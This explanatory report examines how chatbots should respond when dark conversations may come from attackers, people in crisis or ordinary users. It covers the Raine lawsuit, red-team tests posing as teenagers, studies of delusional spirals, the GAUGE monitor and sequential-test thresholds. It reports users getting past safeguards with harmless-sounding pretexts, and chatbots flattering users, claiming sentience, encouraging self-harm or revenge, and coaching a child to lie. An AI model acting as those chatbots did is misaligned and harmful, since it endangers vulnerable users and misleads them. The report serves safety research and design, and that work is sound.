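Many dark conversations are neither attacks nor signs of deterioration, so a developer who combined an attack detector and a crisis classifier into one classifier with only those two labels would mislabel them. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 dark conversations come from novelists, nurses and others with ordinary reasons, 150 from people who are getting worse and 50 from attackers. With these invented numbers, the classifier would get all 800 ordinary conversations wrong, however well it separated the other 200. It would also have to choose one label for a suicidal person who is trying to get past the model's safeguards. And because both labels describe the user, it would miss cases where the model's own replies were making someone worse.

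### When a person in crisis gets round the safeguards

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), they allege that ChatGPT guided their son on a method of suicide and offered to help him write a note. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Fortune (2025) reports that he first used ChatGPT for homework and other everyday tasks, then began to talk to it about his mental health. The family alleges that in December 2024 he told it about his suicidal thoughts and started asking about methods.

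ChatGPT sometimes responded with warnings to a teenager who later died by suicide. His parents say he got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In the filing, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, it argued that any harm might have come from "misuse" or "unauthorized use". It pointed to its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had told it people were ignoring his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson,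 called the filing disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

The public can't yet check most of this. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

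Some of the competing numbers could all be right. ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times and still have given dangerous answers at other times. Fortune reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If the last count is accurate, failure to detect the danger was probably not the main problem, because the systems flagged hundreds of messages while the conversations went on.

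The two sides disagree about who is responsible, but both describe a suicidal teenager who got round the safeguards. A classifier that had to choose between attack and crisis might have labelled him an attacker because of how he asked. Although that label would have described his conduct reasonably well, it would have been dangerous to judge his condition by it.

Behavior that looks like an attack can also be evidence of a crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conversation has a 10% chance of being an attack, a 10% chance of involving a person in crisis and an 80% chance of being ordinary. The chatbot refuses a question, and the user asks it again with a new reason. If half of attackers do this, along with a quarter of people in crisis and one in 40 ordinary users, the chance of an attack rises to about 53% and the chance of a crisis to about 26%. Because both can rise together,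 a developer shouldn't treat a higher attack score as a lower danger score.

The safest response to a disguised request is to withhold the detail whatever the reason given, ask directly about suicide, and keep talking. In later filings, Adam's family raised an objection to continuing the conversation. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in Time that they amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before his death. In the family's account, OpenAI once instructed ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm outright, then revised its guidelines in May 2024 to instruct it not to end them. The *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn.

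If the family is right, ChatGPT continued the conversation without reliably withholding the detail, which is the most dangerous combination. Withholding it more strictly seems a better remedy than going back to refusing outright.

The case is still in its procedural stages. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated it with 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a coordination judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination, and the Raines opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents other plaintiffs, filed three more lawsuits in October and expected them to join the coordinated cases. None of these steps decided whether the allegations are true.

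Other people in distress also behave in ways that would look like an attack to a security engineer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted that message into one conversation after another. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A detector could reasonably flag this as an attempt to defeat safeguards, but the user seems to have been trying to keep a companion.

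Shutting such people out is risky because the chatbot may be the only one they have told. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. For months she had confided openly in a ChatGPT "therapist", in a log of nearly 1,800 pages, while hiding from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist that she was suicidal.

Her case also shows that a chatbot needs to do more than stay in the conversation. ChatGPT recommended the 988 line, and nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, argues that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained human, and that suggesting it isn't enough. A model could therefore help the person tell someone else, for instance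 by drafting a message to a friend or working out what to say to a therapist.

### When the distress is feigned

Some people pretend to be vulnerable, either to obtain content or to find out how a chatbot behaves. The documented examples are mostly tests. Fortune (2025), in a story published the day before the one on message counts, describes how researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, alcohol and hiding eating disorders. With little prompting, ChatGPT wrote suicide letters to parents, siblings and friends. It usually warned the researchers about risky activities, but it gave detailed, personalized plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury once they gave a harmless-sounding reason.

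*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of Snapchat's My AI in 2023. A researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl asked for help planning a secret trip to meet a 31-year-old man. The chatbot gave advice on the trip and on lying to her parents, apparently because it treated the request as ordinary travel planning.

A two-way classifier could label both groups of researchers as attackers, because they were trying to make the model fail. But a real 13-year-old could have written the same messages, which is why the tests were useful. A model that answered carefully only when it suspected a test would pass, while still giving careless answers to real children.

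Text alone may not reveal the pretence. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. Twenty-seven clinicians rated 488 exchanges and judged only 1% clearly artificial. The researchers also found no case in which any of the nine chatbots recognized that it was talking to an automated auditor. Those chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more likely to treat a user as fake, but that would be little use if they also treated real patients that way.

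The safest response is to treat the distress as real and the request as dangerous. The model should not provide dangerous content just because the user is upset or claims to be a student with a presentation to give. Someone who fakes distress to get that content will then receive only sympathy and a crisis line number.

False stories do more harm once the company acts outside the chat, because even one told only to test the chatbot can take human reviewers' time from real cases. This justifies asking more questions before taking such a step, but not making the model colder towards everyone to deter a few pretenders.

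None of these tests measured how often people feign suicidal distress to obtain dangerous content. Most of the testers misrepresented their age more than they faked despair. Designing a general-purpose chatbot around this deception would be a mistake, because nobody knows how common it is.

### Ordinary reasons for dark material

A crime writer may need to write a believable death, a nurse may want to understand a patient, and a content moderator may have to decide whether a post encourages self-harm. After her daughter's death, the journalist Laura Reiley shared the chatbot log with NPR and wrote about it to press the industry to change. A parent in her position could reasonably show a chatbot pages of despairing text and ask what they mean.

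A classifier with only two labels, "attack" and "deterioration", will mislabel all of these users. A grieving parent labeled "attack" gets a refusal, and a moderator labeled "deterioration" gets the same helpline message with every post in the queue.

Even a strong language model makes these mistakes when it labels text for a living person's intentions. Moore and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label messages in their chat logs and set a strict threshold for the most sensitive labels. Two researchers then checked every message that it had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts:

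| Label | Messages flagged by the model | Confirmed by the researchers | Share confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User has suicidal thoughts | 81 | 69 | 85.2% |
| User has violent thoughts | 133 | 82 | 61.7% |

Nearly four in ten of the violence flags were wrong, although every log came from a user who had shown signs of delusion. Everyday traffic contains far more thrillers and far fewer such users, so the share of wrong flags would probably be higher there. Moore and colleagues say it took many rounds of revision to make the model tell role-play from sincere statements, but they don't say how many of the remaining errors involved role-play. The model had only the three preceding messages as context, so more might have helped.

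For most of these users, the safest response is a good answer. The model can write the novelist's scene, including the character's thoughts and what happens to the people left behind. It can explain to a nurse what the warning signs are and how to raise the subject with a patient. It can give a moderator a classification with reasons. If a bereaved person wants to talk about the one who died, the model can do that without treating every sad sentence as an emergency.

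The model should still withhold the details of a method from all of them, because it can't check a claim about someone's job. If claiming to be a nurse were enough to get the details, attackers and suicidal people could make the same claim. Some clinicians do need toxicology that a general chatbot won't give, but a hospital could provide it through its own system, since it already knows who its staff are.

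The model usually only needs to ask once, lightly, whether any of it concerns the user personally. If the user says no, the model can go back to the work and ask again only if something changes, such as a new remark about the user's own life. Bereaved people need a little more attention, because grief can turn into a crisis.

### When the model's replies drive the decline

Sometimes the chatbot contributes to the decline it is supposed to detect. Park and colleagues discuss Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character. According to their account of the transcripts, he wrote about coming home to the character, and the chatbot affectionately urged him to. Neither message explicitly mentioned suicide, so an ordinary content filter would have had little to flag.

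Moore and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such conversations develop. They collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, recruiting some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organization. The researchers wrote 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviors and had a language model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the researchers' majority judgment 77.9% of the time.

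Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to suggest that it was sentient. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

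The study classes more than 70% of chatbot messages as sycophantic in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures look somewhat too high as measures of harm, because they include messages that summarize what the user has said to show understanding. Good listeners do this too, and it occurs in 36.3% of chatbot messages.

Moore and colleagues found that chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56.4% of the 69 confirmed suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. The chatbots discouraged violence after 16.7% of the 82 violent messages. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% and 17%. In one exchange, a user threatened to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he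 still wanted to.

These logs can't show how common such spirals are, because the researchers sought out people who had suffered harm and kept only logs with signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model, although GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusional content. The logs also can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions, because someone who is already deluded may draw more extreme replies and talk for longer. An experiment is more useful for testing causation.

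Weilnhammer and colleagues tested nine chatbots with simulated users. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or a symptom played down. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations of up to ten turns with each chatbot, for a total of 810. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The simulated users could not ask directly for instructions for self-harm or violence, so a rule about withholding methods would have prevented few of the failures.

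The scores generally rose as the conversations went on, fastest with simulated mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations by the shape of that rise:

| Shape | Course of the chatbot's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Almost no escalation |
| Gradual escalation | Concern builds up over the turns |
| Early escalation | Concern appears after the first turn and stays high |
| Recovery | Concern rises, then falls |

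The four shapes came from a clustering method in which the researcher chooses the number of groups, so they are a convenient description and may not be naturally distinct categories. The audit also stopped when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had clearly failed, so it probably missed some recoveries. Still, the early shape matters because a detector that looks only for slow change would miss it.

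Ordinary kindness caused some of the concerning behaviour. Reassurance may comfort most people but help someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder avoid what they fear, and agreement can strengthen a psychotic belief. Conversations with simulated healthy adults who had the same six aims produced much less concerning behaviour. However, the simulated vulnerable users were instructed to provoke a failure, so they were in a sense both patients and attackers. Real patients don't plan their messages that way, so the rates are a poor estimate of everyday risk.

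In the most useful part of the study, the researchers found the first chatbot reply in a conversation that scored at least 7, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. They compared this with a continuation from the original reply. The calmer version made the chatbot's next reply less concerning, and a difference remained over five further turns. That difference averaged about 0.4, apparently in points on the ten-point scale, so one better reply reduced the drift but didn't fully undo it.

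Replacing the user's previous message with a calmer one also made the chatbot's reply safer, and the effect seems to have been stronger. The chatbots were following the user's lead. A developer can't rewrite what a user types, but can change the reply without having to decide who the user is.

Scores also differed greatly between chatbots, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest and Grok 4 highest. Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, which might have favoured Anthropic, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored lowest when GPT-5 did both. Since the simulated users followed the same profiles each time, much of the escalation evidently depended on the chatbot.

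### Scoring the reply instead of the user

Park and colleagues built GAUGE, a monitor for this purpose. It scores how a chatbot's reply shifts the emotional direction of a dialogue. A language model writes a reply piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. GAUGE uses those probabilities to estimate how likely the model was to write each word on a list of emotional words, whether or not it wrote that word.

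It records each likelihood as a logarithm, which is zero or negative and closer to zero for likelier words. Averaging these values over the whole reply gives a list of numbers, *z*. Beforehand, GAUGE has learned a second list, *λ*, from dialogues that people labelled safe or harmful. A positive number in *λ* means that the word is associated with harmful dialogues. The main score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

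score = cos(*λ*, *z*)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher means riskier. Suppose there are only two words, "hopeless" and "calm", and *λ* is (0.8, −0.6). If "hopeless" is the more likely word throughout a reply, *z* might be (−2, −6), which gives a score of about 0.32. If "calm" is more likely, *z* might be (−6, −2), which gives about −0.57. The calculation reuses numbers the model has already produced, so it adds only 2–3% to the running time.

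GAUGE's best version had an AUROC of 0.67 on a test of harmful and safe dialogues, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3. Both scores are closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect score (1.0). In a second test, of 299 requests that are unsuitable for children, GAUGE let through 18 and Llama Guard 3 let through 291. The low count doesn't show that GAUGE can tell unsuitable requests from suitable ones, because a monitor that flagged everything would have let none through, and Park and colleagues report no false positive rate for that test.

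Neither test measured whether a person felt worse afterwards. Empathy can also raise a reply's GAUGE score, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because a reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" contains the kind of word that raises it. A developer who used the score to block replies could end up with a chatbot that avoids naming despair, much like the one in Judd's study that stopped inviting people to say more. The score seems better suited to prompting the model to reread its reply than to blocking it.

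### Changing the model's conduct first

When a conversation takes a dark turn, the model can begin by checking what it has contributed. It may have agreed with an implausible belief, claimed to have feelings, told the user that nobody else understands them, or called an ordinary idea historic. In its next reply, it should stop doing this and correct anything false it has said. This is right whether the user is deluded, suicidal, playing a role or attacking the model, so the model can do it before making any judgment about the user.

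An abrupt change could itself do harm. Many of the users in Moore's logs feared that the company would erase "their" conscious chatbot, and that fear seemed to contribute to delusions about AI developers. If a chatbot that has called itself a soulmate suddenly turns formal, such a user might conclude that someone has killed or silenced it. The model should probably say plainly that its earlier claims were wrong, stay warm, and ask how the user is sleeping and whom they have talked to lately. Nobody has tested this approach on real users in a delusional spiral.

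A model that corrects its own conduct still needs to act on danger. If a user threatens to kill someone, the model should immediately ask direct questions about intent and timing, and the company may need to involve a human reviewer, even if the chatbot helped to create the belief behind the threat. In less urgent cases, the model can watch how the user responds to its changed replies. If the conversation lightens, the model's own behaviour was probably part of the cause. If it continues to darken, the model has more reason to look for a cause in the user's life or intentions.

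## Deciding turn by turn when the cause is uncertain

A model that has corrected its own replies still has to choose the next one without knowing whether the user is attacking it or in a worsening crisis. One way is to estimate how probable each explanation is and how much harm each mistake would do, then pick the response with the lowest expected harm. Nobody has measured most of the numbers this requires. Those in the worked examples are illustrative unless they come with a source, but the arithmetic shows which ones affect the choice.

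### Updating the odds

Suppose the conversation about the man who has stopped answering his phone continues. After the sixth message, the model considers only two explanations and takes a crisis to be five times as probable as an attack, so the odds of attack against crisis are 1:5. It writes the scene without the method. In the seventh message the user rewords the request, and in the eighth the user writes, in the present tense, about their own despair. Under Bayes' rule, each message changes the odds by its likelihood ratio:

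new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

| Message | Assumed likelihood ratio | Odds of attack against crisis | Probability of attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | | 1:5 | 17% |
| Rewords the request after a refusal | 4 | 4:5 | 44% |
| Describes their own despair in the present tense | 1/6 | 4:30 | 12% |

A ratio of 4 would be right if, for example, 40% of attackers and 10% of people in crisis reworded a refused request at this point.

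The estimate that attackers reword four times as often as people in crisis may be too high. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around simulated users whose first question looks harmful but whose aim is harmless. The users' seven moves include rewording the question and pushing back, because people do both when they are misunderstood. If attackers reworded only twice as often as people in crisis, the odds of an attack would go to 2:5 and then 2:30, a probability of about 6%.

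### What each mistake costs

The chatbot should withhold the detail whether the user is an attacker or a person in crisis, so it only has to choose between staying in the conversation and withdrawing. Suppose we rate the harm of withdrawing from a person in crisis at 100, the harm of staying with an attacker while withholding the detail at 2, and the harm of the correct choice in each case at 0. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio between the two harms affects the choice.

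At odds of 4:5, withdrawing has an expected cost of 5/9 × 100, or about 56. Staying has an expected cost of 4/9 × 2, or about 0.9. Withdrawal is cheaper only if

P(attack) × 2 > P(crisis) × 100

so attack has to be more than 50 times as probable as crisis, or about 98% certain if there are no other explanations. Doctors use the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes a rule under which a doctor treats a patient only if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value.

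Other costs give other thresholds:

| Cost of withdrawing from a person in crisis | Cost of staying with an attacker | Withdraw if attack is more than | At 4:5 | At 4:30 |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 50 times as probable as crisis | Stay | Stay |
| 100 | 20 | 5 times as probable | Stay | Stay |
| 100 | 100 | Equally probable | Stay | Stay |
| 10 | 20 | Half as probable | Withdraw | Stay |
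| 1 | 20 | One-twentieth as probable | Withdraw | Withdraw |

If the harm of abandoning a suicidal person is set at 100, the answer at odds of 4:5 changes only when the harm of staying with an attacker exceeds 125. That would mean treating a polite conversation in which an attacker gains nothing as worse than abandoning a suicidal person, which is hard to defend.

This argument is weakest when the model doesn't withhold reliably. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model reveals the dangerous detail if it stays, and that revealing it does 1,000 units of harm whoever the user is. Staying then adds 50 units of expected harm whether the user is attacking or in crisis, and withdrawal becomes the better choice once attack is about as probable as crisis. The case for staying therefore depends far more on how well the model withholds than on how well it identifies what the user is doing.

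Models seem to differ a lot in how much their replies worsen over a conversation. Zheng and colleagues scored the most harmful reply in each conversation from 1 to 5. When users explained their harmless aims over several turns, the average score was higher than that of the first reply by 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.4 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of this rise is automatic, because longer conversations offer more chances for a bad reply. A flat refusal on the first turn gave no lasting safety advantage, which is another reason not to rely on early withdrawal.

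The 100 is a value judgement that no experiment will settle, but writing it down at least lets other people argue with it. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, defend such judgements with the precautionary principle that doing nothing is unacceptable when a threat to life is plausible but nobody can quantify it.

### Adding ordinary use

Most people who write about dark subjects are neither attackers nor in crisis, and needless caution has a downside for them too. The next table adds these users and lists continuing the task separately from continuing while also asking about suicidal thoughts. The model withholds the detail in every row.

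| Response | Attack | Crisis | Ordinary use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on with the task | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Carry on and check on the user | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Suppose the odds of attack, crisis and ordinary use start at 1:5:44, and attackers reword a refused request four times as often as people in crisis or ordinary users do. A rewording then changes the odds to 4:5:44, which puts the chance of a crisis at about 9%. The expected loss is now 4.9 for carrying on, 17.7 for withdrawing and 1.0 for checking on the user, so checking is best even though the user is probably just a writer.

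With these numbers, checking is better than carrying on whenever a crisis is more than one-fiftieth as probable as ordinary use. Crises are much rarer than that in everyday traffic. If 0.15% of users were in crisis and everyone else was ordinary, the average loss per user would be about 1.0 from checking on everyone and less than 0.1 from carrying on, so the question is worth asking only after some sign of distress. Repeating the question requires a higher probability of crisis. If the loss to a novelist from a third question in one evening is 5 instead of 1, a crisis has to be at least a tenth as probable as ordinary use to justify asking.

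Withdrawal can still make sense when a crisis would do little to explain the request, as with a request for malware. If a crisis has been ruled out, withdrawal is the better choice once an attack is more than five times as probable as ordinary use.

### A stricter threshold is not better evidence

Developers often adjust a model's caution through its system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested what such prompts change. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, then separated two quantities:

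*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

*H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. As in the PsychoPass study, *d*′ measures separation, here between safe and unsafe requests. A lower *c* means only that the model refuses more readily.

The average *c* was 0.302 for prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 for prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models had a lower *c* when refusal came first. The effect on *d*′ was much smaller and less consistent. If *d*′ stayed at 2.4, roughly the level in the study, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%.

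The three leading commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, and the study compared safe requests with unsafe ones, not attackers with people in crisis. But the same pattern would probably hold here, with a prompt that makes a model more cautious about manipulation also making it withdraw from more suicidal users as well as more attackers.

### Rare cases and repeated checks

A classifier's flag is also a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio. MindGuard 8B, the crisis classifier from Sword Health, catches 95% of risky turns with a false positive rate of 5.4%. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of risk by 0.95/0.054, or about 18. How much that is worth depends on the odds beforehand, as these figures for one million turns show:

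| Share of turns that are risky | Risky turns caught | Safe turns flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.7% | 35,150 | 52,002 | 40% |
| 0.15% | 1,425 | 53,919 | 2.6% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 53,973 | 0.9% |

The 3.7% comes from the test set of Farinhas and colleagues, in which psychologists played patients. OpenAI estimated the 0.15% as a share of weekly users, so it is illustrative when used as a share of turns. OpenAI's estimate for messages is 0.05%.

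A balanced test set would hide the problem, because if half the turns were risky, 95% of the same classifier's flags would be right. Spittal and colleagues criticize suicide studies that recruit equal numbers of cases and controls, because this makes precision look far better than it would be in a clinic.

Suicide is even harder to predict over short periods. Teismann and colleagues modelled a risk assessment of psychiatric patients who had just left hospital. For each suicide it correctly predicted, the assessment would produce about 77 false alarms over a year but about 4,600 over a single day, because so few patients die by suicide on any given day. When a model decides what to write next, the relevant period is the next few hours, so it should respond to the danger a user expresses now rather than try to forecast a death.

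Repeated checks add false alarms here too. Conversations in the MindGuard test averaged about 17 user turns, so with independent errors the chance of at least one alarm in a harmless conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.054)¹⁷ ≈ 61%

If the errors all clustered in the same few conversations, the figure could be as low as 5.4%. If the errors were independent, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.3% per turn to keep the rate per conversation at 5%.

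A better approach is to set the threshold for whole conversations from the start. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents, where an alarm means that a task is likely to fail. To adapt its method to chats, a developer would record the highest risk score in each of a set of harmless conversations, then set the threshold above nearly all of those scores. The developer would need at least 59 harmless conversations to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms at or below 5% of conversations, and at least 299 for a limit of 1%.

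*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that a single threshold calibrated on whole sequences did about as well as more elaborate tests and raised alarms earlier. But calibration couldn't make up for a poor signal. On conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, the monitors used Llama Guard's scores and caught fewer than 80% of the harmful cases.

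The calibration examples also have to resemble live traffic. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) pairs its attacks with harmless conversations of the same length on matching topics and sets the threshold on a mixture of both. To distinguish attacks from crises, the mixture would also need conversations with people in despair.

### Wald's sequential test

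A system can add up evidence across turns until it has enough to decide, instead of judging each turn afresh. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a US Navy captain had complained that firing a fixed number of test rounds was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see the result much sooner. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

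The test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the messages so far:

*L* = ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

The designer chooses two error limits. Here α is the accepted chance of mistaking a crisis for an attack, and β is the accepted chance of mistaking an attack for a crisis. These give two boundaries:

*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α)

If *L* reaches *A*, the test decides on attack. If it falls to *B*, the test decides on crisis. Anywhere in between, it waits for another message. Mistaking a crisis for an attack is the worse error, so suppose α is 1% and β is 20%. Then *A* is 80 and *B* is about 0.20. One invented run might go like this:

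| Message | Assumed ratio | *L* | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Rewords the request | 4 | 4 | Continue |
| Describes their own despair | 1/6 | 0.67 | Continue |
| Asks for the detail again | 2 | 1.33 | Continue |
| Answers a question about suicidal thoughts at length | 1/4 | 0.33 | Continue |
| Drops the request and drafts a message to a sister | 1/3 | 0.11 | Decide on crisis |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. In a simulation by QuantEcon with error limits of 5% and 10%, the test needed an average of 1.59 observations, and its actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%. The two explanations in that simulation were easy to tell apart. Attacks and crises share many signals, so the test would take much longer to distinguish them.

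A chatbot can wait to decide on the cause, since it can keep talking with the user and withholding harmful details until the evidence improves. If it concludes that the user is in crisis, it should change the support it offers but never release those details.

The error limits don't account for the starting odds or the costs, so a limit that sounds strict can still be too loose for the decision. With starting odds of 1:5, reaching *A* = 80 brings the odds of attack only to 16:1, well short of the 50:1 that would justify withdrawal. Reaching 50:1 requires an *L* of 250, which means cutting α to about 0.3%.

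### Where the test breaks down

The simple form of Wald's formula above assumes that each observation is independent of the others once the explanation is fixed, which isn't true of messages in a conversation. Suppose a user rewords the same request four times. If each attempt has a ratio of 4, the ratios multiply to 256 and take the odds from 1:5 to about 51:1, just enough to justify withdrawal. But someone who has reworded a request once is likely to do it again, whatever their reason, so later attempts add little evidence. If the ratios were 4, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, the odds would be only about 1.6:1. A system that counts each attempt at full value could withdraw from someone who is merely persistent.

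The remedy is to compare how probable each message is under the two explanations, given everything written before it. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate such a ratio by training a classifier on partial sequences and dividing its odds by the odds in the training data. If the ratio is exact, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the sequence runs. With α at 1%, at most one crisis conversation in 100 would ever reach a ratio of 100 in favour of attack. This guarantee doesn't hold for an estimated ratio, so the researchers still calibrate the threshold on real examples. A chatbot developer would need long, reliably labelled conversations from both groups, and these are scarce.

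The test also assumes that the same explanation holds throughout the conversation, but a user can start the evening well and end it in danger. Suppose a system compares crisis with ordinary use, and ten cheerful messages each halve the odds of crisis. Together they divide the odds by 1,024, so a later message that is 100 times as probable in a crisis as in ordinary use still leaves the odds at about a tenth of their starting value. Quality-control engineers handle sudden changes by not letting the running total fall below its starting point. A crisis monitor could do the same, though it would raise more false alarms.

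Attackers can change their behaviour once they learn what a system rewards. Schirmer and colleagues point out that a monitor is no more robust to adversaries than the signal it uses. If enough attackers began to describe despair in the present tense, the ratio for that message would rise from 1/6 towards 1, and the odds in the example would stay at 4:5. Staying and withholding would still be the response with the lowest expected loss, so the choice wouldn't change.

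### When a question is worth more than a decision

A question is worth asking if some answer would change what the model does next. By that standard, questions are of little use in choosing between staying and withdrawing. At odds of 4:5, an answer would have to be more than 62 times as probable from an attacker as from a person in crisis to justify withdrawal, and no answer is likely to provide evidence that strong. Questions are more useful when the model is choosing what kind of help to bring in.

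Suppose there is a 20% chance that a user is in imminent danger. Alerting the user's trusted contact needlessly does 10 units of harm, and failing to alert anyone when the danger is real does 100. The expected harm is 0.8 × 10 = 8 from alerting at once and 0.2 × 100 = 20 from doing nothing.

The model could first ask whether the user intends to act and how soon, and alert the contact only after a "yes". If 80% of users in imminent danger and 10% of other users would say yes, needless alerts add 0.8 units of harm and missed danger adds 4. Counting the annoyance and delay caused by the question as 1 unit brings the total to 5.8, the lowest of the three options.

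With these numbers, asking first is best only when the probability of danger is between about 2.5% and 28%. Below that range, asking does more harm than it prevents. Above it, the model should raise the alert immediately and ask its questions while help is on the way. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the medical version, in which a doctor orders a further test only if the probability of disease lies between a "test threshold" and a "test-treatment threshold". If the needless step were a police visit with a harm of 50, the range would be about 7% to 68%, so there is more reason to ask before taking drastic action.

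These results depend heavily on honest answers. If only 40% of people in imminent danger said yes, the loss from asking first would be 13.8, and alerting at once would be better. That is a serious worry, because some suicidal people hide their thoughts.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that makes this calculation for ambiguous requests. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how much better the assistant would do with that answer than by acting now. The system asks the question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

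On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained specifically to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so a developer can't assume that a model will ask more often if it thinks longer.

REVOIR also learned to skip questions when the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards. This is a useful guide for dark conversations, where questions matter most before steps that are hard to undo. If the model misjudges the tone of a scene, the novelist will say so, so the model may as well write it without asking. But a suicidal person whom the model has wrongly dismissed may close the app, and the model can't take back dangerous details once it has given them.

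However, the method assumes that the user and the assistant want the same outcome, so the simulated user answers truthfully. That assumption fails for attackers. Zheng and colleagues found that, across 14 models, the first reply met 10.5–37.6% of the user's harmless information needs, and this rose to 37.0–75.2% once users had truthfully explained themselves over several turns. Their users were harmless by design, so the results can't show how often the same explanations would be false.

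## Training a model to make the distinction

A model learns what an attack or a crisis looks like from examples that people have labelled. The labellers usually have only the text and almost never know the user's true state, so a "crisis" label is their judgement of what the text shows. If they mistake frightened people for manipulators, the model will learn the same mistake, and a test labelled by the same people will count it as correct.

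### Four sources of labels

| Source | What the label records | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | An expert's reading of the text | Depends on the expert's training and tolerance for risk |
| Model judges | Another model's reading of the text | Passes on the judge's blind spots |
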